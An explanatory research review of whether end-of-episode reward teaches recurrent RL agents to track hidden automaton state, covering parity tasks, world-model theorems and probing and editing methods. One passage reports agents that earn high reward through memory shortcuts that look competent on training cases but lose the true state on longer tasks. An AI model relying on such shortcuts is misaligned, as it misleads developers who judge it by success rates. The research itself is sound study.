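# Whether Reward at the End of an Episode Teaches Agents to Track Hidden State

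## The question and the claims in dispute

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Often the agent cannot observe everything its success depends on. For example, the right action for a customer support agent may depend on whether the customer has already proved their identity, even though the latest message doesn't show it. The agent has to infer this from earlier events and remember it. Researchers want to know whether a reward given only at the end of the task, and based only on success or failure, can train an agent's neural network to do this.

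### The training loop and the agent's memory

At each step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment moves to a new condition that depends partly on that action. An episode is a run of steps from a fresh start to a finish. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines as a mapping from the history of observations and actions to a probability for each possible action. An episode's return is the sum of its rewards, and training searches for the policy with the highest average return.

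Many environments give rewards during an episode, as a video game does with points. A terminal reward comes only at the end, and in the experiments most relevant here it is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The reward at every other step is zero, so the return of a 32-step episode is either 1 or 0. The return doesn't show how many choices decided the outcome, or which ones.

A policy that depends on the history needs somewhere to keep it. A recurrent neural network has a memory for this purpose, a fixed-length list of numbers that the network recomputes at every step from its previous contents and the new observation. In the notation of Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ), where h is the memory and o the observation, and further layers turn hₜ into a choice of action. One common design, the gated recurrent unit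 or GRU, first computes a candidate for the new memory. It then computes gates, numbers between 0 and 1, that fix how much of the candidate replaces the old contents. A gate near 0 preserves an entry and a gate near 1 overwrites it. (Engineers call h the "hidden state", which is unlucky in this context, because h belongs to the network and the state in dispute belongs to the environment.)

Training usually adjusts the weights inside f together with the layers that choose actions. If terminal reward is the only training signal, anything f learns to preserve beyond what its starting weights already preserved is due to the final reward of 1 or 0.

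### Parity and other hidden automata

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) studies the question with a family of small tasks. One of the simplest is parity, in which the agent sees a sequence of 0s and 1s, one symbol at a time. The agent chooses the symbol on some steps, and the environment draws it at random on the rest. The agent also sees whether the current step is its own and how many steps remain. The reward at the end of the episode is 1 if the number of 1s is even and 0 if it is odd.

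Suppose a six-step episode opens with 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and the agent chooses the last symbol. There have been three 1s, so the agent must send a 1. If the third symbol had been a 0, there would have been two 1s, and the agent would have to send a 0. An agent that looks only at the last two symbols cannot tell these histories apart, even though they require opposite actions.

An agent that knows the running parity wins every time it controls the last step. When the environment draws the last symbol, the agent wins half the time, whatever it did before. If the agent controls half the steps on average, its best possible success rate is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. An agent that sends symbols at random wins 50% of the time, so tracking parity can raise the success rate by at most 25 percentage points over random play.

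Parity is an example of a hidden automaton, a machine with finitely many states that updates its state on each input symbol. A transition function δ gives the next state from the current state and symbol, qₜ₊₁ = δ(qₜ, aₜ), and some states count as accepting. Parity has two states, even and odd. A 1 switches the state, a 0 leaves it unchanged, and only "even" is accepting. The agent sees the symbols but never the state. The control probability, c, is the chance that the agent rather than the environment chooses the next symbol. At c = 1 parity is trivial, since the agent can send 0 every time and remember nothing. At c = 0 the agent has no influence. Allchin set c to one half in most experiments, so the agent had to cope with symbols it did not choose.

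The mod_k tasks use the same rules with a different machine. The symbols spell out a binary number from left to right, and the episode succeeds if the number is divisible by k. Adding a digit b to the end of a binary number doubles it and adds b, so the remainder r becomes 2r + b, reduced modulo k. An agent in mod_5 that sees 1, 0, 1, 1 passes through the remainders 1, 2, 0 and 1, which is correct because 1011 is eleven, one more than a multiple of five. The machine has k states, so raising k gives the agent more to keep track of. The case k = 2 is an exception because a binary number is even when its last digit is 0, so mod_2 requires no memory beyond the latest symbol. Parity also has two states, but it depends on every symbol since the start of the episode.

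### History, latent state, belief state and world model

Discussions of what an agent "knows about its environment" tend to run together several things that parity makes easy to separate.

The history is the record of what the agent observed and did. After twenty steps of the parity task, 1,048,576 different strings of symbols are possible. The latent state is the part of the environment's condition that the agent never sees, and here it has only two possible values. An agent could in principle store the whole history and compute the parity at the end. Storing only the parity is enough for choosing well and takes less memory, which matters when a network's memory is small and episodes are long. Whether training finds that solution is an open question.

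A belief state is a probability for each possible latent state, given everything observed and done so far. It matters when observations leave real doubt. The agent, or an engineer who knows the rules of the environment, can update it in two moves, which Zhu sets out: first predict where the state has gone, then correct the prediction with the new observation by Bayes' rule. For latent state s,

bₜ(s) ∝ P(oₜ | s) × Σ P(s | s′, aₜ₋₁) bₜ₋₁(s′),

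where the sum runs over every state s′ the environment might have been in a step earlier. An example from Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, shows how far beliefs and states can come apart. A hidden bit is either 0 or 1. One action resets it to a fair coin flip, another holds it fixed, and after each action the agent gets a noisy reading of it. If the reading is wrong one time in five, a single 1 after a reset puts the probability that the bit is 1 at 80%, and a second 1 raises it to about 94%. Longer runs of holding give ever more distinct probabilities. The environment has two latent states and infinitely many belief states.

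In tasks of this kind, the best action depends on the whole history "or equivalently on the belief", a standard result given in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on training objectives for agents with partial observations. In parity, the starting state is fixed and each symbol changes it by a fixed rule, so a correct belief always puts probability 1 on a single state. Allchin therefore says that the experiments do not test belief tracking. The agent has to learn the rule in training, but after that it has nothing to guess within an episode. It has to compute a known function of what it saw and remember the result. Success or failure at parity is thus stronger evidence about computing and remembering than about whether reward can teach an agent to weigh uncertain evidence.

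A world model predicts what actions will do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an approximation, within a stated error, of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each next state, and distinguishes it from a representation of the current state alone. In parity, a representation of the current state records that the count is odd, while a world model predicts that a 1 would make it even. Whatever updates the agent's memory must implicitly contain some of the parity rule, but an agent can update a running parity as symbols arrive without being able to predict the effect of a symbol it hasn't received. Baltieri and colleagues make a related point about the noisy bit. If the agent follows a fixed routine that never holds the bit for more than two steps, only finitely many beliefs occur, and a compact memory can support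 that routine perfectly without representing what longer holds would do.

The dispute over terminal reward is mainly about latent state, and evidence about world models bears on it only indirectly. A network can represent the environment's states without matching them one for one. Zhu warns against confusing the learned representation with the underlying state, since the network builds the representation from its history and may divide the world up differently. For example, a network might use several patterns of activity for "odd", depending on how many steps remain, and still represent the parity.

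### What it means to install a representation

Allchin asks whether terminal reward can "install" latent state, that is, whether training on the reward can create the network's representation of that state. A network can also represent the state because it did so before training began, or because it learned to from another training signal, such as an added objective of predicting the next observation.

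High reward on a memory task does not show that reward built the memory, even when the reward comes only at the end, because the network may have had that memory before training. Wang and colleagues froze the recurrent part of their networks at its random starting values and trained only the other layers. In one test, the agent sees a single bit at the first step, then only zeros, and at the last step receives +1 for naming the bit and −1 otherwise. Agents with a frozen GRU succeeded every time at delays of up to 128 steps, as did agents with a trained GRU. The random GRU evidently kept enough of a trace of the first input that the reward only had to teach the other layers to use it.

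This result can't be assumed to hold for parity, which requires the network to flip the stored bit on every 1 rather than just retain it. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents with frozen recurrent networks failed at counting tasks, though those agents learned by a single training method. A similar concern applies to pretrained language models, which may already carry part of a task's state before reinforcement learning starts.

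Anyone who claims that reward taught a network to track hidden state needs to compare the trained network with the network before training and account for every other signal it received. They also need to examine the network's internal activity, because behaviour alone does not show what the network represents. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read the hidden state from that activity.

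### Three claims

The strong claim is that terminal reward cannot teach an agent to represent latent state. Because this claim is universal, one sound counterexample is enough to refute it. The counterexample would be a network that did not represent the state before training, received no signal except terminal reward, and represented it afterwards. The claim has some intuitive appeal because a teacher who labelled the parity at every step of a 32-step episode would supply 32 corrections, while the reward is one number that does not specify the parity. Failed training runs are much weaker evidence for the claim than a counterexample is against it. A run might fail because the network is too limited to represent the state or because the training method is poor, and even a failure with neither problem is evidence only about the task tested.

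Allchin considers the strong claim but rejects it as a "too-strong reading" of the study's first results. Under a deliberately weak training method, probes could not recover the state from any of the network designs tested, including one that represented the state perfectly when trained on the correct answers. Allchin then wrote down two rival explanations, a weak method or an inherently uninformative reward, before running the comparison to distinguish them. With a stronger method, and terminal reward still the only signal, the network learned to represent part of the state.

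Allchin does not attribute the strong claim to any other researcher. Two related papers raise a milder concern. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that a sparse terminal reward "tells an agent little about its steps", and propose a way to learn more from it. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026), which compares ways to encode beliefs, describes training through policy gradients alone (nudging the policy toward actions that earned more reward) as "sparse and indirect" supervision. Having little information per episode makes learning slow or unreliable, but it does not follow that the information never accumulates across episodes, and neither paper argues that it cannot.

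The weaker claim is that terminal reward can teach an agent to track latent state, but that recovery of that state is partial, varies between training runs, and depends on the task, the observations and the optimizer (the method that turns rewards into changes in the network). This claim would be false if every apparent success had another source, such as memory present in the random network, or if recovery proved complete and dependable across training methods and tasks. Parts of it could also fail separately. If researchers changed only the optimizer and found the same recovery each time, the claim that recovery depends on the optimizer would have to be dropped. Without these specifics, the claim would be only that reward "sometimes helps", which would be nearly impossible to refute.

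The remaining claim is the inference that an agent earning high reward must have learned the state. Someone can doubt both this and the strong claim, since reward may be able to teach the state without always doing so. An agent that scored close to the best possible on a task without carrying the state would be evidence against the inference. The inference also needs a baseline for what counts as high reward. Allchin set aside a task in which the string must contain 0010 at some point, because random play already does as well as the best play, so a perfect score on it is not evidence of memory.

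Even where random play does badly, a policy with only partial memory can earn most of the available reward. For an eight-step version of mod_7 with c = 0.8, Allchin calculated that a policy using only the last symbol can reach 71% of the best possible reward, compared with 18% for random play, and that a policy using the last four symbols can reach 96%. An agent can therefore score highly after forgetting the start of the episode. In Allchin's experiments on randomly generated automata, training did produce agents that earned high reward without tracking the state, but only rarely.

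More careful versions of the inference have been proved. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, observes that classical theory shows only that an agent *can* act optimally by using belief states, and proves that an agent that performs well enough must keep certain distinctions in memory. The proof covers only the distinctions that the tasks test. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals in a fully observable environment must have learned a world model. They also prove that this conclusion fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. One terminal reward on one task is a much narrower test than either proof assumes, so neither supports the inference in its general form.

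The inference also raises the safety concern. Developers commonly judge an agent by how often it succeeds, and Allchin has in mind agents that carry out support procedures, compliance checks and sequences of calls to software tools. If such an agent has learned a shortcut that earns reward on the training cases, it can look competent until the procedure gets longer or noisier, or the cases come from a new source. In mod_7, the policy that remembers four symbols would score nearly perfectly on eight-step episodes, which would give a developer little reason to suspect that it had lost the count.

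## What an agent must remember to earn the reward

Anyone who knows the rules of a hidden automaton can calculate how often the best possible agent would succeed, and how much of that success an agent with a poor memory could still reach. Allchin works backwards from the end of the episode. Let V(q, r) be the probability of finishing in an accepting state when the automaton is in state q, r steps remain, and the agent chooses as well as possible whenever it has control. With no steps left, V(q, 0) is 1 if q is accepting and 0 if it is not. With r steps left,

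V(q, r) = c × maxₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − c) × meanₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1).

The first term covers the chance that the agent has control and picks the symbol a with the best prospects. The second covers the chance that the environment draws a symbol at random.

For parity at c = 0.5, the recursion gives the same 75% optimum as before. With one step left, one symbol leads to "even", worth 1, and the other to "odd", worth 0, so the value of either state is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. With two steps left, both symbols lead to a state worth 0.75, so the value is again 0.75, and it stays there for episodes of any length. Allchin divides success rates by the optimum to get a normalized reward, so perfect play scores 1. Random play on parity scores 0.5 / 0.75, or 0.67, so a score of 0.67 on this task is not a sign of learning. On mod_3, random play has a normalized reward of 0.48.

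The recursion also shows which choices matter. In parity, both symbols are equally good until the last step, but in mod_3 the agent has to use the state before then too. With one step left, remainders 0 and 1 are each worth 0.75, because the right final digit makes the number divisible by three, but remainder 2 is worth 0 because neither digit does. An agent at remainder 1 with two steps to go should therefore send a 1, which leads to remainder 0, rather than a 0, which leads to remainder 2.

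### How the agent's play changes what it must remember

Early choices in parity don't affect the best achievable success rate, but they can make the agent's job easier. Suppose the agent makes the count of 1s even at every step it controls. It then only has to track whether it has seen an odd number of 1s since its last controlled step (or since the start, if it hasn't had a turn yet). At c = 0.5 it rarely has to look back far. In a long episode, only about one in 32 of its turns comes after more than four environment symbols in a row.

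Under this policy the short count always equals the latent state. Under random play, the agent's own symbols leave the total odd half the time, and from then on the short count is right only half the time. A network that had learned only the short count would therefore seem to represent parity when it chose its own symbols, but not when someone else chose them. Allchin describes an even simpler strategy, in which the agent records one random symbol and later sends it again to cancel its effect. The agent then has to remember recent symbols but doesn't have to keep a running parity.

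An agent that plays parity perfectly still needs a memory that distinguishes odd from even among the histories it can encounter. Suppose its memory is identical after two histories of the same length, one odd and one even, and that its own play can produce both. The environment might then draw the same symbols after each, leaving the agent only the last step. Its memory would still be identical, so it would act the same way in both cases and sometimes lose a game it could have won. The agent that evens out the count meets this requirement easily, since no history is odd right after its turn.

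### Finite-memory ceilings

For tasks where a partial memory earns partial reward, Allchin calculates a finite-memory ceiling, the best success rate available to a policy that uses only the last m symbols. In the eight-step mod_7 task from the previous section, with c = 0.8, the recursion gives an optimum of about 79%, and random play wins about 14% of episodes. The ceilings fall between them:

| What the policy uses | Share of the optimum |
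|---|---|
| Nothing (random play) | 0.18 |
| The last symbol | 0.71 |
| The last two symbols | 0.76 |
| The last four symbols | 0.96 |
| The full state | 1.00 |

A simple policy shows why agents with little memory can score so well. An agent that always sends 0 needs no memory, and it wins whenever the environment also sends only 0s. At c = 0.8 the environment sends a 1 on a tenth of all steps, so this happens in 0.9⁸, or 43%, of episodes, which is more than half the optimum.

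An agent that keeps its reward above 0.76 of the optimum cannot be relying on the last two symbols alone. A reward below the ceiling does not show how much an agent remembers, because an agent may remember everything and still choose badly. Because of sampling error, Allchin, who built this case to train a language model on, does not treat one measurement above the four-symbol ceiling as proof that the agent used the full state. Exceeding a ceiling also rules out only one kind of limited memory, a fixed window of recent symbols. In parity, the short count is a single bit that can depend on symbols any distance back. An agent that has this bit can play perfectly, so no level of reward could show that it lacked the full running count.

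### Why a belief state is enough, and when less will do

When observations leave the latent state uncertain, the belief state replaces q in the recursion. Nayebi traces the standard result that the belief is enough for optimal action to Sondik (1971) and Kaelbling and colleagues (1998). The result holds because the belief determines both the expected reward if the episode ends now and the probability of each observation after each action. Together with the action and observation, it also determines the next belief. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore have the same expected reward under any plan. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) turns this argument into a proof by induction on the number of steps left.

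The result is about a single agent. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that when two agents see different things, a belief about the world alone is not enough, because each must also predict what the other will do, which depends on what the other has seen.

"Sufficient" means that an agent with the belief needs nothing more, but the agent may need only part of it. Suppose the noisy bit from the previous section, whose readings are wrong one time in five, stays fixed, and the agent must name it after five readings. If the first three readings are 1s, the last two cannot change the best answer. The correct probability that the bit is 1 still changes, ending at 80% if both are 0s and at 99.9% if both are 1s, but an agent that has stored only "answer 1" loses no reward. In some two-agent problems, depending on the penalty for failing to coordinate, the best joint policy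 ignores the observations, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that a learner that discovers this "is behaving correctly".

The same reasoning applies to hidden automata. Two states are interchangeable if they have the same optimal value and the same best actions however many steps remain. Allchin grouped states this way in 153 randomly generated automata and found fewer groups than states in 28 of them. An agent may be able to merge states that this grouping separates.

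Nayebi's memory theorem shows what an agent must remember to keep its loss low. It applies to pairs of histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite bets on some future event. Suppose the event has a 90% chance after one history and a 10% chance after the other. An agent whose memory is identical in both cases must bet the same way, or randomize with the same odds, and so loses on average 44% of the success it could have had on that pair. If the two chances lie at least γ above and below one half, the average loss is at least 2γ / (1 + 2γ) multiplied by how often the agent confuses such pairs. Low loss therefore limits how often it can confuse them. The penalty vanishes as γ shrinks to zero, and there is no penalty for losing distinctions that no bet depends on.

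### The theorem on general agents

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger conclusion, that the agent must have a world model, but they also assume more about what the agent can do. Their environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, fixed transition probabilities and a route from every state to every other. The agent sees the state at every step, takes a goal as an input and follows a deterministic policy. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action, or a choice between several such sequences. The proof assumes that for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the failure rate.

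From such an agent's choices alone, an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ of the true probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a transition that happens half the time, an agent with n = 101 and a failure rate of 0.5 yields an estimate within 0.1 of the true probability. The bound is tighter for longer goals and lower failure rates.

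The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose the transition has probability 0.3. The agent can succeed by starting with action A and then getting the transition at most k times in 20 attempts, or by starting with action B and then getting it more than k times. Its first action commits it to one branch. At k = 5, the second branch is more likely to succeed (58%), so a perfect agent starts with B. At k = 6, the first branch is more likely to succeed (61%), so it starts with A. The switch shows that the agent typically gets six transitions in 20 attempts, which corresponds to a probability of 0.3. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, so the bound depends on the failure rate.

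The theorem first appeared under a stronger title, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025). The proof shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment. Richens and colleagues note that it does not show that the agent uses this information to plan.

Short-sighted agents are an exception. If every goal concerns only the state right after the first action, the agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for all such goals whatever the value of a given transition probability, so nobody could recover that probability from its behaviour.

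They also tested the method on agents that did not meet the worst-case condition. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely on some goals, yet the average error of the recovered model was low and fell as the agents mastered longer goals. The condition may therefore be stricter than the recovery method needs in practice.

### One task with a terminal reward

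This theorem doesn't cover an agent trained only on parity, because the proof relies on offering the agent a series of choices, which is impossible when it has only one goal. Reward at the end of the episode is not the obstacle, since the theorem's goals are also either achieved or not achieved. Parity at c = 1 is a counterexample to any single-goal version of the theorem. The agent that wins by always sending 0 would behave the same way if a 1 left the state unchanged, so its policy contains no information about what a 1 does.

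The hidden state is a second obstacle. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly and see only partial observations, provided the failure rate is below one half. The result holds even if every state looks the same, because the agent can reach the relevant state by wandering at random, with no time limit, and needs to reason only about which branch to choose at the start. It shows that the agent knows how the environment behaves, but the agent may know this without ever knowing which state it is in. The goals must also refer to the true states. Cifuentes notes that if they refer only to observations, an optimal agent need not know the transition probabilities. Terminal reward in a hidden automaton depends on the true state, so parity meets that condition, but the extended theorem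 still requires many goals.

Nayebi requires good average performance rather than success on every goal, and allows hidden states. The range of goals again limits the conclusion. Even perfect answers to simple bets show only whether an event is more likely than not. To find the actual probability, an observer has to offer the same bet against a range of known odds.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether the original premise can hold for real agents. They prove that, for any failure rate below 1, an imperfect deterministic agent that acts only on the current state will exceed that rate on some sufficiently long goal. An observer therefore can't get unlimited accuracy from such an agent just by assuming ever longer goals. They instead certify individual transitions, using goals whose best success rate depends only on the transition being certified. An agent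 might then have an accurate model of the login step of a web task and a poor model of pages it never needs. Their procedure takes the true transition probability as an input, so it can only check an agent's model against a known environment.

In practice, the agent may not need many goals. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) recovered an accurate world model from an agent trained on only four goals in Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm. Across networks of different sizes, agents with higher returns had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error. The method uses the agent's Q-values, its estimates of future reward for each action, which carry more information than its choices alone. Four target positions for an arm also involve much more of the environment than one yes-or-no condition on a string of bits.

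All of these theorems assume an agent that already performs well. Richens and colleagues suggest that training on many tasks could produce world models because low failure rates require them, but their proof does not show that any training method reaches those rates. Similarly, in parity, an agent that wins 75% of episodes at c = 0.5 must separate the odd histories it meets from the even ones, while one that wins 50% need not remember anything. The existence of a better policy does not mean that rewards of 1 and 0 will lead training to it.

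## How researchers test whether the state is represented

To test whether an agent's network represents the hidden state, Allchin follows four steps in a fixed order. Allchin first measures the agent's normalized reward, then trains a probe to read the state from the network. The third step is to check that the same kind of network can represent the state at all. The last is to edit the network's activity and see whether the agent's actions change as expected.

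### Reading the state with a probe

The automaton's rules give the true state at every step, so a researcher can record it alongside the network's activity over many episodes. In Allchin's experiments, the activity is the list of numbers fed into the network's final layer, which chooses the action. The main probe is linear. It computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each possible state and picks the state with the highest sum. Training adjusts only the probe's weights. The researcher then scores the probe on episodes that weren't used to train it.

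Accuracy is hard to interpret by itself because some states are more common than others. The probe gap is the probe's accuracy minus the majority rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. If parity is even half the time and the probe is right 70% of the time, the gap is +0.20. The largest possible gap differs between tasks, so Allchin also computes

recovery = (accuracy − majority rate) / (1 − majority rate).

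The parity probe's recovery is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.40. If an automaton spends 80% of its time in one state and a probe is right 90% of the time, the probe's accuracy is only 0.10 higher than that of always guessing the most common state. Its recovery is 0.50, though, because it makes half as many errors.

### Ruling out other reasons for a probe's success or failure

A probe might learn the task instead of reading the answer from the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this by giving each word an arbitrary grammatical label and training probes to predict those labels. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorizing which label goes with each word. A linear probe and a nonlinear one (a small neural network) scored 97.2% and 97.3% on real parts of speech, but 71.2% and 92.8% on the arbitrary labels. The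 nonlinear probe's accuracy on real parts of speech was therefore much weaker evidence about the network than the linear probe's.

Allchin includes a check of this kind, but it has limits. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to design them for whole sentences. The same difficulty applies to an automaton's state, because it depends on a whole string. Control scores also depend partly on the network. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes read a randomly initialized network instead of a trained one.

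Splitting the data by episode also prevents a probe from succeeding by recognizing the episode. A network's memory changes little from one step to the next, and neighbouring steps often share a state, so a probe trained on step 11 of an episode can succeed this way when tested on step 12. Allchin first split the data by individual steps and later redid the analysis by episode. Individual probe gaps changed by less than 0.02, so recognizing episodes had not produced the original results.

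A linear probe can also miss a state that the network does represent. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without ever showing it the board. Linear probes for the contents of each square never got below a 20% error rate, but a nonlinear probe got down to 1.7%. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found that the network recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99.6% accuracy on the same network, against about 75% for black and white. Converting one code into the other means reversing the answer on every second move, which a linear probe cannot do. A linear probe could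 miss a parity agent's state for the same reason, for example if the agent stored whether the count of 1s and the number of steps remaining are both odd or both even.

Nonlinear probes can find such codes, but they can also compute the state themselves when the network has not. As Hewitt and Liang point out, if a network's activity preserves the whole input, a sufficiently powerful probe can learn any task from it. For example, if a network only stored the last eight symbols, a nonlinear probe could compute their parity. A linear probe could not, so its success is better evidence that the network did the computation. Allchin tried both kinds on agents trained on 153 random automata. Recovery with a linear probe was below 0.5 on 106 of them, and recovery with a nonlinear probe was still below 0.5 on 103 of those, so few of the failures came from the probe being linear.

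Testing a probe on the agent's own play can inflate the probe's accuracy. For example, if the parity agent makes the count even on each of its turns, a probe could predict the state partly from whose turn it just was. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrated the problem on artificial text data, using a representation that did not contain the probed concept. Probe accuracy was about 50%, as it should be, when the concept was unrelated to the network's main task. Accuracy rose as the two became correlated, because the probe used the main-task feature to predict the concept.

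To break such correlations, Allchin also probed the trained networks on randomly played episodes. Recovery stayed below 0.5 on 102 of the 106 automata where it had already been below that level, and it fell below 0.5 on ten others. On mod_5, it fell from 0.48 to 0.26. Random play may also produce histories that were rare in training, which could lower recovery for a different reason, so both measurements are useful.

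Finally, researchers have to compare a probe's accuracy on the trained network with its accuracy on the same network before training. Always guessing "empty" for an Othello square gives a 47% error rate, but Li and colleagues got an error rate below 30% by probing an untrained network. Allchin found that part of the state was already readable in pretrained language models before reinforcement learning on short episodes.

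### The capacity bound

A probe may fail because the network cannot represent the state. Allchin checks this by training the same network design directly on the correct states, using strings from random play. A GRU reached perfect accuracy on the counting tasks, even on strings four times as long as those in training. A network limited to a fixed window of recent symbols fell to chance on the longer strings. A transformer, the design behind most language models, scored 0.55 on parity at those lengths, also close to chance. A GRU that fails to learn parity from reward could therefore have represented the state but did not learn to, whereas a transformer might fail on long strings with any training signal.

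A low capacity bound may only mean that the supervised training was too short. The GRU needed 104,000 labelled examples, ten times the default, to reach perfect accuracy on a task based on the check digit in EAN product barcodes. A researcher who stopped at the default might have blamed the network design. A high bound is more conclusive because it proves that some setting of the weights represents the state.

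### Perception gaps and planning gaps

Allchin uses these measurements to sort failures. An agent has a perception gap if recovery is below 0.5 even though the capacity bound shows that its network could represent the state. It has a planning gap if recovery is at least 0.5 but normalized reward is below 0.85. ("Perception" is a loose name, since the agent sees every symbol.)

The barcode task produced a perception gap. The agent's normalized reward was 0.82 short of the optimum, but the probe gap was only +0.03. Nonlinear probes and random-play data gave the same result. But the agent's reward alone was enough to show that it performed badly. Random digits pass the check one time in ten, and the best policy at c = 0.5 succeeds 55% of the time, so the agent's normalized reward of 0.18 is what random play would earn.

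The planning gap appeared on ends_with_1000, in which the string must end in 1000 and the state is how much of that pattern the latest symbols match. The probe gap was +0.62, but normalized reward was only 0.41. Allchin concludes that the agent represented the state without converting it into reward. The low reward may have another explanation, because optimal play doesn't require the state. Each of the last four symbols has only one acceptable value, so an agent can track the number of steps remaining and send 1, 0, 0, 0 on the last four steps whenever it has control. This succeeds in 0.75⁴, or 32%, of episodes, which is the optimum. The agent had not learned this schedule, and learning it would have raised its reward without better use of the state.

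The labels also depend on the cutoffs. Moving the recovery cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the number of perception gaps among the 153 random automata from 86 to 116. The planning label is more sensitive to its cutoff. Of the 47 automata without a perception gap at the standard recovery cutoff, 15 have a planning gap if adequate reward is defined as 0.80 of the optimum, 21 at 0.85 and 31 at 0.90.

One objection to the perception label is that an agent might sensibly ignore differences between states that don't affect its choices. Allchin therefore rescored the probes after merging the states that the optimal-play calculation treats as interchangeable, and no automaton changed category. This answers only part of the objection, because the merging rule keeps the states of ends_with_1000 separate even though an agent can play that task perfectly without telling them apart.

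### Editing the network's activity

A probe can read information that the agent never uses. In controlled tests, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could accurately extract a property from a network even when the network's task didn't require it. To test whether an agent uses the information, researchers change the network's activity and observe how the output responds.

Suppose a parity agent has the last move and the count is odd, so it is about to send a 1. A researcher leaves the string unchanged but shifts the network's activity along the direction that the probe uses to distinguish odd from even, until the probe's output changes to "even". If the agent relies on its stored parity, it should now send a 0. Any large enough disturbance might change the action, so the researcher also makes edits of the same size in random directions as a control.

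Allchin ran this test on seven policies that were also trained to predict the true state. The edits changed the action in the way the automaton's rules imply in 32% to 68% of cases, depending on the policy, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits. This shows that an agent can learn to use a state it represents, but not that terminal reward alone teaches it to, because these policies were given the correct states in training. Allchin also tested policies trained only on reward, using the task ends_with_101. The edits had the expected effect in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits. At least one policy apparently used the state, while others responded no more than they did to random edits. An agent can also play this task perfectly by watching the steps remaining, so a policy that ignores the state may not need it.

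Edits have worked well on some other networks. When Nanda and colleagues edited the Othello network to flip the colour of a disc, its predicted moves averaged 0.10 errors when checked against the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the edit. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changed the routes of an agent in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, by adding probe-learned directions to its memory. These edits succeeded much more often than edits from random probes.

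Researchers can also erase part of a memory instead of rewriting it. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) studied recurrent agents that typically needed about 250 steps to settle on a solution. Starting them with the memory of an agent that had already settled cut this to about 50 steps. When the researchers randomized the parts of that memory most correlated with the state, settling again took about 250 steps, even though the rest of the memory was intact.

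A failed edit is ambiguous because the probe may have picked a direction that the network doesn't use, even if the network uses the same information elsewhere. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this happens in probes that predict continuous quantities, such as the probabilities in a belief state. If the directions in the analysis are uncorrelated with one another, the probe's weight on each one is

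w = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance between activity in that direction and the target, σ² is the variance of the activity, n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Take a direction that barely varies, with a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001. With no penalty, its weight is 10. A direction with a covariance of 1 and a variance of 5 gets a weight of only 0.2. If λ/n is 0.1, the first weight falls to about 0.01 and the second hardly changes.

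Emneby and colleagues tested this on a transformer that predicts the output of a random process with three hidden states. Without a penalty, a probe recovered the belief state almost perfectly, but edits based on it barely affected the network's predictions. They then chose the penalty that made edits work best. Edits based on the resulting probe changed the predictions largely as the correct beliefs required, with an average squared error about a hundred times smaller. This probe was less accurate than the unpenalized one, even on held-out data, so choosing by held-out accuracy would have selected the wrong probe. The analysis does not directly cover classifiers like Allchin's, which choose among separate states.

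Large language models show a similar mismatch. *Decodability is not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) examined a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The features most aligned with the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those that most affected the model's output. Removing features that appeared in both groups flipped the output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in an image network that counts objects. Activity in the middle layers influenced the answer even though probes could barely read the count from it. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the image regions containing the objects, but that activity no longer affected the answer.

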